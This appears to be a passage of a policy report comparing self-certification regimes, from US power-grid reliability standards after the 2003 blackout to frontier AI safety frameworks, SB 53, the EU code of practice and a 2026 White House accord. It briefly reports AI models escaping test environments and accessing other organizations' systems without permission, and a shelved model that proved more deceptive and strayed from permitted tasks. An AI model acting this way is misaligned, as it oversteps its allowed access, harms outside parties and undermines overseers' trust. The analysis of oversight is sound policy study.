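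From 15:05, FirstEnergy lost three major transmission lines because they touched overgrown trees. Other companies phoned to report problems, but FirstEnergy's operators discounted the warnings because their own outdated information showed nothing wrong. By about 15:46, the only way to prevent the blackout was to cut off at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron. Nobody tried this, though it might already have been too late. Smaller lines then overloaded, and at 16:06 the loss of another major line started a cascade that broke up the northeastern grid in about six minutes.

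The investigation listed seven violations of NERC's rules. FirstEnergy committed four of them, including failing to make its system safe after losing the first line and failing to tell its neighbours about the emergency. The other three concerned MISO and PJM, the coordinator for a neighbouring region. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* concluded that violations had contributed directly to the cascade and that NERC's monitoring had been too weak to catch them in time. Audits were irregular, and a company that failed one did not have to fix the problem. NERC also depended on funding from regional councils, whose members were the companies it oversaw.

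Fines alone might not have prevented the blackout, because some of the rules were vague or incomplete. NERC had no specific standard for trimming trees near power lines, and tree contact disabled the first three major lines that FirstEnergy lost. NERC's voltage rules were ambiguous enough for FirstEnergy to interpret them as allowing inadequate practices. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force therefore argued that the standards had to be clear as well as mandatory. Ontario had made NERC's rules mandatory in May 2002, but that could not protect it from a failure that began in Ohio.

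### How the 2005 law works

Congress still took nearly two years after the blackout to pass the legislation. In November 2003 the House approved the final version of the energy bill, but a Senate motion to end debate won only 57 of the 60 votes it needed, as the Congressional Research Service's *Summary of Electricity Provisions in the Conference Report on H.R. 6* records. Many opponents objected to a clause, unrelated to the grid, that would have protected makers of the petrol additive MTBE from lawsuits. A new bill without that clause passed the Senate by 74 votes to 26 in July 2005, and President Bush signed it on 8 August.

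The law divides the work between industry and government:

1. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) certifies one private organization to write the standards. The organization must be independent of the companies it oversees but give them and other interested groups fair representation. FERC chose NERC in July 2006.
2. NERC drafts a standard with the help of industry experts and puts it to a vote of its stakeholders.
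3. FERC approves the standard or sends it back. It can order NERC to deal with a particular problem but cannot write the standard itself.
4. An approved standard binds everyone who uses, owns or operates the main transmission grid, including public utilities that are otherwise largely outside FERC's control.
5. NERC and its regional organizations check compliance and impose penalties, subject to FERC's review. FERC can also investigate and enforce the standards on its own.

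This arrangement, which some proposals for an AI standards body would copy, relies on the industry's expertise but gives a public agency the final decision.

FERC's *Mandatory Reliability Standards for the Bulk-Power System* (2007) approved 83 of the 107 standards NERC had proposed, but ordered NERC to improve 56 of those 83. FERC wanted more information before deciding on the other 24. The rules took effect that June and applied to more than 1,400 companies and other bodies, which could be fined $1,000 to $1 million a day, according to ElectricNet (2007).

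### What industry still does for itself

| | Before June 2007 | Since June 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standards | Industry, through NERC | Industry, through NERC, with FERC's approval |
| Who checks compliance | The company, with uneven regional audits | The company, regional organizations, NERC and FERC |
| Who can punish a violation | Nobody in most of the country | Regional organizations, NERC and FERC |

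A regional organization can still ask a utility to self-certify that it complies with selected standards, but it can also audit the utility, make spot checks, demand data and investigate complaints. This makes signing a false certificate riskier, because an auditor may come later and can start a penalty case.

Under the mandatory system, companies also report their own violations to NERC. They reported more than half of the first 1,400 themselves, according to The Electricity Forum's *NERC submits first set of violation notices*. NERC's chief executive took this as a sign of a growing culture of compliance. Companies may also have expected gentler treatment if they confessed before an auditor found the problem. Either way, NERC learned of violations it might otherwise have missed.

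NERC later gave companies more responsibility again. Akin Gump (2014) describes NERC's plan to let companies with strong compliance programmes take the lead in finding, fixing and reporting less serious violations under its oversight. This is safer than the old voluntary system because NERC can withdraw the privilege and impose a penalty.

### Did the blackout cause the change?

The case for crediting the blackout with the move to mandatory standards is that Congress had failed to act before it, despite six years of requests from the industry and two major western blackouts. The blackout gave 50 million people personal experience of the problem, and a binational investigation then named mandatory rules as the most important remedy. According to the Southeast Missourian's *Power grid needs more controls by feds, governors say*, FERC chairman Pat Wood told a congressional hearing in September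 2003 that no federal body had direct responsibility for the grid's reliability.

But the reliability provisions were already in both chambers' bills before the blackout, and the task force mainly asked Congress to pass them. The Senate still blocked the legislation three months after the blackout. An important change between then and 2005 was the removal of the unrelated clause on MTBE. Congress might well have passed the same provisions in 2005 even without the blackout.

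The blackout's effect on NERC is easier to see. By November 2004 NERC had turned its policies and planning standards into 90 measurable standards, which took effect on a voluntary basis in April 2005, four months before the law. This preparation helps explain why FERC could approve the first binding set only nineteen months after the president signed the bill. The blackout probably made everyone move faster, but there was already a bill and an organization ready to do the work.

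### Has the grid become more reliable?

In its *Final Report on the Implementation of the Task Force Recommendations* (2006), the blackout task force expected mandatory standards to make service more reliable but did not guarantee an end to blackouts.

In the twenty years after the 2003 blackout, no blackout in the United States or Canada affected as many people. This is weak evidence that the new rules worked, because under the voluntary system 38 years passed between the blackouts of 1965 and 2003 without another on that scale. Utilities also bought better monitoring equipment after 2003, and some would have done so without a legal duty. The 2007 standards did at least fill one obvious gap by covering trees near major lines, and some of NERC's first violation notices went to companies that had not controlled those trees properly.

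Critics complain that the process is slow, and the history of the cold-weather standards supports this criticism. In February 2011, freezing temperatures disabled power plants in Texas and neighbouring states. Investigators recommended better winter protection, but NERC responded with a voluntary guideline, repeating on a smaller scale the mistake of relying on voluntary standards that the 2005 law was meant to correct. In February 2021, a worse freeze left more than 4.5 million people in Texas without power, and over 200 died. FERC approved the first mandatory cold-weather standards that August, and they took effect in April 2023, twelve years after the first warning.

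Some delay comes from giving the industry a vote. In 2010 FERC ordered NERC to change its procedures because voters could reject a standard that FERC had told NERC to produce. But FERC might not be much faster if it wrote the standards itself, since it would need to find the same technical knowledge and consult the same companies.

Utilities have complained about the paperwork. In the early years of mandatory standards, a missing document could lead to a lengthy enforcement case even if it posed little danger to the grid. NERC introduced a shorter process for minor violations in 2011, and in 2013 FERC let it retire 34 requirements that added little to reliability. Mandatory standards made an existing problem more expensive, since the blackout task force had already criticized NERC's rules in 2004 for being administrative and technical instead of focusing on results.

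### An old technology in a new market

By the time the grid's rules became mandatory, engineers had run interconnected systems for decades and agreed on the basic principle of preparing for the loss of any one component. NERC had to clarify its rules and fill gaps, but it did not have to work out what makes a grid safe. Its experience therefore offers little guidance on how to write a standard for a new technology when experts do not yet know what to measure.

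Utilities also had an unusual reason to want their competitors regulated, because a badly run company can black out its neighbours within minutes. A food company does not normally suffer physical damage when a rival uses an unsafe ingredient. Few other industries are likely to ask for enforceable rules as early or persistently as utilities did.

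## Frontier AI safety frameworks: what they require and what is meant to replace them

A frontier AI safety framework is a developer's own document stating which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what safeguards it will apply if it finds them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023, and by early 2026 eleven other companies had adopted similar documents. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but California and the European Union now require the largest developers to have one. In September 2026, six US companies also promised the White House that outside auditors would check their safety controls. Under nearly all of these arrangements, the developer still decides how much risk is acceptable.

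### How a framework works

Most frameworks consist of if-then commitments. If tests show that a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer must have specified safeguards in place before proceeding. Developers call the level of capability that triggers the safeguards a capability threshold.

Anthropic's framework is a useful example because the company has revised it often in public. The latest version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July 2026 and keeps the basic structure of a complete rewrite from February 2026.

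One set of thresholds concerns chemical and biological weapons. At the lower threshold, Anthropic's main worry is that a model could help people with fairly modest resources and expertise make such weapons, so its researchers test the model's knowledge of biology. Anthropic (2026) reports that its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low. But the tests do not prove that the risk is high, because knowing about laboratory work is different from being able to do it. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models come out before they finish.

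Anthropic applied the safeguards, which it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), as a precaution in May 2025 because it could not rule out the danger. Filters called classifiers read what users type and what the model writes, and block dangerous material. Customers with a legitimate need for looser filters must undergo extra vetting. Security measures protect the model's weights, which are the numbers produced by training that a thief would need to run a copy.

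Two other thresholds concern the models' own behaviour and their effect on research. The first is high-stakes sabotage, in which a model with access to sensitive systems manipulates how developers train or deploy its successors. The second is automated research fast enough to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Anthropic promises less for these than for weapons. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organization GovAI, Anthropic commits to describing the model's capabilities and its own monitoring at the sabotage threshold. It commits to pursuing the relevant goals in its public safety plan at the research threshold.

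Anthropic's staff run the tests and judge the results, and a Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance. Every three to six months the company publishes a Risk Report. The report assesses the overall danger from its models, including some that only its employees use, and explains why the company decided to proceed. When that decision rests partly on how little a model adds to existing risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose directors, must approve the report.

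Outside review is limited. The February version required an independent reviewer to examine a Risk Report only if two conditions were met: the model could automate or greatly accelerate the work of top research teams in sensitive fields, and Anthropic had removed significant material from the public text. An April amendment let the trust request a review and gave it the power to approve the reviewer. Another outside party checks each year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, but Anthropic could follow them all and still misjudge a model. Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic will in effect be "grading its own homework" for now.

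### Promises made until regulation arrived

AI companies were already treating such promises as temporary before the first framework was published. In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, gave the White House voluntary commitments on testing and security. The companies intended these to remain in effect "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", but set no date for the change.

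Anthropic took a similar view of its framework. At the UK's AI safety summit in November 2023, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called such policies a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it. Anthropic recalls hoping they would become industry standards or inform new laws. It also expected some later safeguards to be difficult or impossible for one company to achieve alone, and hoped governments would be ready to help by then.

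OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework as a beta version in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its own framework in May 2024. That same month, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to publish a framework by the next summit, in February 2025, and to define the thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They could change their approach as the science developed if they explained why. Unlike the 2023 commitments, the Seoul text did not set regulation as the end point for its promises.

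### Early lapses and revisions

After a year, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and listed several shortfalls on its update page for the policy (2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it try several times and keeping the best answer. Others were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy called for. Anthropic judged that none of this had posed more than a minimal risk.

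The next version of Anthropic's policy, in October 2024, extended the interval between tests from three months to six. Anthropic argued that rushing made the tests worse, which is plausible. But it relaxed the deadline after missing it, and the public knew about the lapse only because the company chose to disclose it.

In May 2025, the month it first applied ASL-3, Anthropic also narrowed that level's security standard. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, but the revision excluded all sophisticated insiders, so the company no longer had to protect its model weights against a skilled employee acting alone. Anthropic called the revision minor. A month earlier, OpenAI had loosened its own framework by reserving the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

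### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

The larger change came on 24 February 2026, with Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. Version 3.0 dropped that language. It also turned some of the hardest requirements, including security strong enough to stop a foreign government from stealing model weights, into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic will now adopt these measures only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead.

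Anthropic gives three main reasons. First, the thresholds turned out to be much more ambiguous than it had expected, so reaching one did not persuade anyone else to act. Second, US politics had shifted towards competitiveness and away from safety rules. Third, a single company might be unable to meet the higher requirements. Anthropic cites a RAND report that found the highest level of security for model weights was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. It also argues that if it paused alone, less careful developers would take the lead.

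The old rules also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automated research, because it could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to make a case that it had dealt with the resulting risks. The company acknowledged that ruling out that a model had crossed it was becoming difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later the rewrite removed that threshold, kept only a much higher one, and no longer committed Anthropic to making the case. Anthropic had published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway, which gave outsiders some of the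 evidence.

Critics saw the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as a broken promise. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that Anthropic abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He concedes that it was easy to get the impression that the company had bound itself.

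The texts only partly support his defence. Williams and Freund found that the 2023 exception was limited to an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, broadened the exception to cover any competitor about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Readers of the original policy therefore had good reason to think the commitment was firm.

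Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to view it more favourably. They reason that Anthropic had three options if it could not meet its own requirements. It could pause and fall behind. It could invoke the exception, which would tempt it to argue that the extra risk was small even when it was not. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which they consider the most honest option. They also note that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguards. Their main concern is that other companies will copy the weaker commitments but not the new Risk Reports. They add that if competition is the problem, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation than it has.

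The rewrite also dropped nuclear and radiological risks and a reference to cyber operations, which had been under assessment but had never been a full category. By the end of September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organizations' systems without permission. None was a catastrophe, so leaving cyber operations out of a policy on catastrophic risk may still be defensible, but a company that writes its own standard also decides which hazards the standard covers.

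### OpenAI's disputed release and its shelved model

California's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. The group read OpenAI's framework as requiring extra safeguards at that level, in case the model pursued goals its developers did not intend, and said OpenAI had not put those safeguards in place.

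OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant the safeguards only for models that combined high cyber capability with the ability to act on their own over long periods, and that its tests indicated this model lacked that ability. It planned to clarify the wording and said it was confident it had complied with the law.

OpenAI may well have described its original intention correctly. But it drafted the rule, interpreted it, and ran the tests that determined whether it applied. A regulator who disagreed would have to prove that OpenAI had violated an ambiguous document that it wrote itself.

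A second episode reflects better on internal testing. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that in September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model does what its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was permitted to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

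This is good evidence that a company's own tests can stop a commercially important release. But the day after the report, the New York Times revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI now faces a class action over one of those incidents, a breach at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Outsiders can't easily tell whether stopping a release or dismissing warnings is more typical.

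### California's SB 53 and the laws that followed

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025. Its main duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. A company of this size must publish a framework that explains, among other things:

- how it sets and tests for capability thresholds
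- what safeguards it applies, and how it judges whether they are adequate
- how it uses outside assessors
- how it protects unreleased model weights
- how it manages risks from models that only its own staff use.

The company chooses the content of its framework but must then follow it, review it every year, and publish any material change within 30 days with a justification. It must also publish a report with each new frontier model and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to that office, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including for false statements about catastrophic risk. The law also protects certain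 employees who report serious dangers.

SB 53 therefore changes who sees the evidence and who can punish a false claim, but the developer still writes the standard and checks its own compliance. An earlier draft would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed this before passing the bill.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and lawmakers then amended it to resemble California's SB 53. It takes effect in January 2027 and will give developers 72 hours to report an incident. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeated violations, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the law. Illinois has also followed California's approach, according to the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026).

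### The EU's code of practice

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act, a binding law, has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Official technical specifications, known as harmonised standards, will eventually set out how to do this. Until such a standard exists, developers can rely on a code of practice to show that they comply.

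Independent experts drafted the code, with comments from companies, researchers and civil society groups, and published it in July 2025. A developer that signs the safety chapter must write a framework, define the level of risk it considers acceptable and send the EU's AI Office a report on each model. It must also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find anyone qualified. The last exception allows for the kind of shortage that delayed Europe's rules for diagnostic tests, but it also gives developers less reason to help train evaluators.

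OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses must still meet the underlying duties and show in some other way that it complies. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine violators up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A European standard is meant to replace the code, but the code has no expiry date. The Commission first asked Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on a different part of the Act, which covers high-risk uses of AI such as recruitment. They missed the original deadline of April 2025. A standard for frontier models raises harder scientific questions, so the code may have to remain in use for years.

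### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

The US federal government has no comparable law. In August 2026 it agreed with the leading developers on a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. On 29 September President Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a further agreement, known as both the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

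Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also prevent models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
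3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the response.

The third layer goes further than SB 53, which only requires a developer to explain how it uses outside assessors. But the agreement creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves, partly because outsiders would find such complex models hard to examine. Duball points out that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. Trump's list of agencies that would deal with misuse left out the Federal Trade Commission, which pursues companies for deceptive claims.

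The signatories also did not agree on what comes next. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. Amodei and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, both called the agreement "a start". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, contrasts Amodei's remark with that of Trump's adviser David Sacks, who treated the agreement as an accomplishment in itself. Duball calls it a stopgap until federal legislation, but Trump opposes such legislation. The companies' 2023 commitments were more clearly temporary, because they referred to regulation that would come.

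### Deadlines before standards

Dates came only after the government set up a task force to follow up. Trump's Super Intelligence Force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, began work in October and told developers to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 3 December the task force met the six signatories, with SpaceX representing its subsidiary xAI. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists what they agreed.

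| What each company has promised | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own model-safety team | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for its technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The promises remain voluntary, and there is no deadline for completing an audit. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, quotes the White House saying the auditor will "monitor model safety". That could mean anything from testing models directly to reading the minutes of safety meetings.

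The order of the deadlines is also awkward, because a company can hire its auditor a month before it has minimum standards for the auditor to apply. If the auditor helped to write those standards, it would be judging its own work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns about this kind of conflict and says the agreement does not define who is qualified to carry out an assessment or what independence requires. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with very different audits. The gap she describes is real, although her firm sells AI assessments and would benefit from stricter requirements. By contrast, the Pentagon's suspended cybersecurity programme had 110 written controls and a body that accredited the assessors.

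Supporters can reply that the voluntary agreement took effect at once, while Congress has been deadlocked for years. The agreement has also produced public dates that journalists can check within weeks. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the agreement a positive step in many ways but says it leaves questions unanswered.

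### The four questions applied

| | Who writes the standard | Who checks compliance | Who sees the evidence | Who can punish a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The developer, on topics set by law | The developer | The public, with redactions; a state office receives incident reports and risk summaries | The attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | The developer, on topics set by law | The developer, with a state office overseeing the law | The public, with redactions; the state office receives incident reports | The attorney general |
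| EU code of practice | Independent experts wrote the code; the developer sets its own limits on risk | The developer, usually with outside evaluators | The EU's AI Office | The European Commission |
| Joint Commitment | The developer | An internal team and an outside auditor | A committee of the developer's board | Nobody specified |

The European arrangement changes self-certification the most, but the company still makes the initial judgement about acceptable risk, which the AI Office can challenge. California can punish a company for a false statement but does not require an outside check. The Joint Commitment, the other American approach, promises an outside check but has no penalty. If a company is covered by both, its auditor's report might become evidence in a California enforcement case. That could make the audit more useful, but it would also give the company a reason to keep the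 audit's scope narrow.

### Federal bills and proposals for auditing

Three major proposals in Congress would give the federal government a larger role, but none has become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

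The proposals differ in how much control they would take from developers. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would depart most clearly from self-certification, because it would require government approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm others. Most of its measures would start after 18 months.

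Other proposals rely on private assessors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) sets out four levels of assurance. The lowest resembles the limited outside testing that developers already arrange, and the highest would be rigorous enough for countries to rely on in a treaty. Such a scale would show readers of the Joint Commitment's audits how much each auditor had examined. Accountants have started to build something similar for businesses that use AI agents. Desai describes a joint scheme that combines an established type of security audit with quarterly technical testing of the agents.

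California also considered a bill, SB 813, introduced in 2025, that would have let the state designate independent private bodies to certify AI models. Certified developers would have received some protection in lawsuits. This would have given companies a reason to seek certification, but it might also have encouraged them to look for the most lenient certifier. The bill did not become law that year.

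Under the Joint Commitment, the six companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Those meetings could develop into an industry standards body, and some people want one modelled on the power grid's standards body, which needs a federal agency's approval for its standards. So far, nobody outside the companies has the power to approve or reject what the signatories write.

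### Would publish-and-comply laws lead to stronger ones?

The best case for SB 53 is that it will produce the evidence that later laws need. Ziosi and colleagues start from the problem that governments may lock in measures that do not work if they regulate too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own safeguards, because they have most of the expertise, but requires them to disclose their methods and report incidents. Officials can then learn which practices work before they impose any on the whole industry.

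Some evidence already supports this view. Legislators learned from company frameworks what a safety framework could contain, and Anthropic cites SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU code as results of that influence. Compulsory reports are also likely to reveal more than voluntary ones, as NHTSA found when it began requiring crash reports from developers of self-driving vehicles. Ziosi and colleagues write that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". They want California to develop a stronger system of outside evaluation and make sure that serious incidents reach the government. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, and another writer has moved to the state office that receives the incident reports. The report therefore reflects the views of people who are unusually well informed but not detached.

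The opposing argument is that these laws make company-written standards permanent by giving them legal status. SB 53 has no end date, and a developer that has built a compliance department around it will be reluctant to start again under a different law. Developers can also truthfully say that the state already regulates them.

Requiring companies to follow their own frameworks also rewards cautious drafting, since modest promises are easier to keep and precise, demanding ones create legal risk. Anthropic now has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its statutory obligations, alongside its more ambitious Responsible Scaling Policy. It may have good administrative reasons for this, since legal requirements differ between jurisdictions, but its legal duties could end up based on the document that promises less. The OpenAI dispute gives companies' lawyers a further reason to remove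 any sentence that a watchdog could interpret strictly.

Weak drafting would also make the frameworks less useful as evidence. If each developer defines its thresholds differently and describes its tests in general terms, regulators cannot easily compare the documents. Incident reports are more promising because the law, rather than the company, defines a critical safety incident. But regulators would still learn little from them about a danger that had not yet caused an incident.

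Both arguments could be right, since a law can produce useful evidence that nobody acts on. SB 53 does give officials regular occasions to look at the evidence. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the incidents developers report, and California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions each year, including which models and companies the law should apply to. The law does not require anyone to propose an external safety standard or an outside check.

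## What decided whether self-certification was replaced

Of the ten arrangements below, only FDA's seven-week waiver for commercial antibody tests and the power grid's voluntary rules were fully replaced. Europe has replaced self-certification for new diagnostic tests but not yet for all the older ones.

| Arrangement | Promised successor | Time elapsed | Ending so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food ingredients (US) | A final rule on safety notices | 19 years, 1997 to 2016 | Conversion into a permanent rule; FDA proposed mandatory notices in 2026 |
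| Light-sport aircraft (US) | None | 22 years since 2004 | Permanent from the start |
| Private spaceflight (US) | FAA safety rules, possible from 2012 | Nearly 22 years since 2004 | Repeated extension, now to 2028 |
| Self-driving vehicles (US) | A voluntary review programme, then a performance standard | 10 years since 2016 | None yet; NHTSA withdrew the programme in 2026 |
| Defence suppliers' cybersecurity (US) | Audits by accredited assessors | 7 years since the 2019 announcement | None yet; the Pentagon suspended the audits in 2026 |
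| Software suppliers' attestations (US) | Federal checks on a sample of attestations | 19 months, 2024 to 2026 | Repeal without a government-wide successor |
| COVID-19 antibody tests (US) | FDA review of each commercial test | 7 weeks in 2020 | Replacement |
| Laboratory-developed tests (US) | FDA oversight, phased in from 2024 | 49 years, 1976 to 2025 | Defeat of the successor in court |
| Diagnostic tests (EU) | Certificates from notified bodies | 9 years since the 2017 law | Replacement for new tests, repeated extension for older ones |
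| Power grid (US) | Enforceable standards | 10 years from the 1997 request to Congress | Replacement |

Six explanations might account for these differences. Each fits at least one case well and fails in at least one other.

### What the law does if nobody acts

Light-sport aircraft and private spaceflight are the best evidence that it matters what the law allows when no standard exists. Light-sport aircraft makers couldn't use the cheaper route to market until they had a standard, and they soon had one. Standards came much more slowly in private spaceflight, where companies could carry passengers without them.

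The harshness of the default does not explain what happened with Europe's diagnostic tests or the power grid. Test makers faced a very harsh default, losing the right to sell, but legislators postponed it twice because hospitals needed the tests. The grid's voluntary rules were replaced even though they would have continued indefinitely if Congress had done nothing.

A harsh default seems to work only if the government is willing to let it take effect. Doing so is much easier before customers depend on the product.

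### Whether a measurable standard already existed

Government scientists could check an antibody test by counting its wrong results. By contrast, NHTSA has no performance standard for self-driving cars, and developers still assess themselves.

Defence contracting had a detailed standard and a scoring formula, but the Pentagon suspended the audits anyway. A standard was therefore not enough to keep an outside check in place, though none of the ten cases shows a check lasting without one. The standard did not have to be ready when reform began, since NERC made its rules measurable while Congress was still debating the law.

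### Whether there were enough assessors, and who paid them

The European extensions fit this explanation closely. The Pentagon's suspension fits less well, because the shortage it cited was still only a forecast.

Delay also contributes to the shortage of assessors, because few organizations train or hire them for work that may never come. When assessors are scarce, it is therefore better to stagger the timetable for ending self-certification than to remove the end date.

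European manufacturers and American defence contractors pay their own assessors, and in both cases the replacement for self-certification stalled. The government paid for the antibody-test programme, which did replace self-certification. Three cases are too few to show that who pays decides whether self-certification is replaced. There is much better evidence that who pays affects what assessors report.

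### Whether a visible failure could be traced to self-certification

So many companies sold unreliable antibody tests in 2020 that FDA could not blame one careless firm and had to change its policy.

The Zodiac breakups were more clearly linked to self-certification, but the FAA dealt with that design and later extended self-certification to larger aircraft. When a single product fails, a regulator can have the product fixed and keep self-certification. Even the law that resulted from the 2003 blackout was already before Congress when the blackout happened.

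### Whether leading firms wanted the change

Utilities wanted enforceable rules and eventually got them, while space companies mostly wanted more time and got that.

But the utilities still waited ten years, so industry support was not enough by itself. It was not always necessary either. FDA already had the legal power to end its antibody-test waiver without the manufacturers' consent. Support from leading firms probably matters most when a legislature has to act and opponents have many chances to block it.

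### Whether outsiders had data that could show the regime failing

FDA lacks such data on food ingredients because it cannot count the substances that companies never reported to it. NERC's trial, by contrast, showed Congress the extent of the problem.

Self-driving vehicles fit the pattern less well, because compulsory crash reports have led to recalls but not to a replacement for self-certification. In light-sport aviation, the FAA responded to poor inspection results by increasing its oversight of the existing system. Good data may even help self-certification survive by letting officials correct its worst failures.

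### Which explanations survive

The legal default best explains whether self-certification was replaced, but only if delay hurts the firms and the government is willing to impose that harm. A usable standard and someone competent to apply it also seem close to necessary. Failures and data seem to speed up replacement when a successor is already available. Industry support matters mainly when replacement requires new legislation.

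The cases cannot support much more than that. One counterexample can show that an explanation does not account for the outcomes by itself, but six yes-or-no explanations have 64 possible combinations, and there are only ten cases. Both full replacements also had several advantages at once. Antibody tests had a measurable standard, government testing, an obvious failure and an agency with undisputed power. The grid had willing firms, a standards body, a record of violations and a blackout. Nobody can tell from these two cases which advantages led to replacement. The explanations also come from the same histories they are meant to explain, so they were bound to fit them to some extent.

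The cases are also not independent. Three involve FDA and two involve the FAA. One presidential administration cancelled the software checks, withdrew the self-driving programme and suspended the defence audits. The plans for software and self-driving cars both appeared in the previous administration's last week, and might have failed whatever their merits. Politics doesn't explain everything, though, since the same administration that dropped them proposed mandatory notices for food ingredients. The six explanations also leave out legal authority, which determined the outcome of FDA's rule on laboratory-developed tests.

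### Does replacing self-certification improve safety?

An outside check can be formally required and still change very little. The best evidence comes from a randomized experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which has required heavily polluting plants to submit yearly environmental audits since 1996. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, under rules that looked strict. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports.

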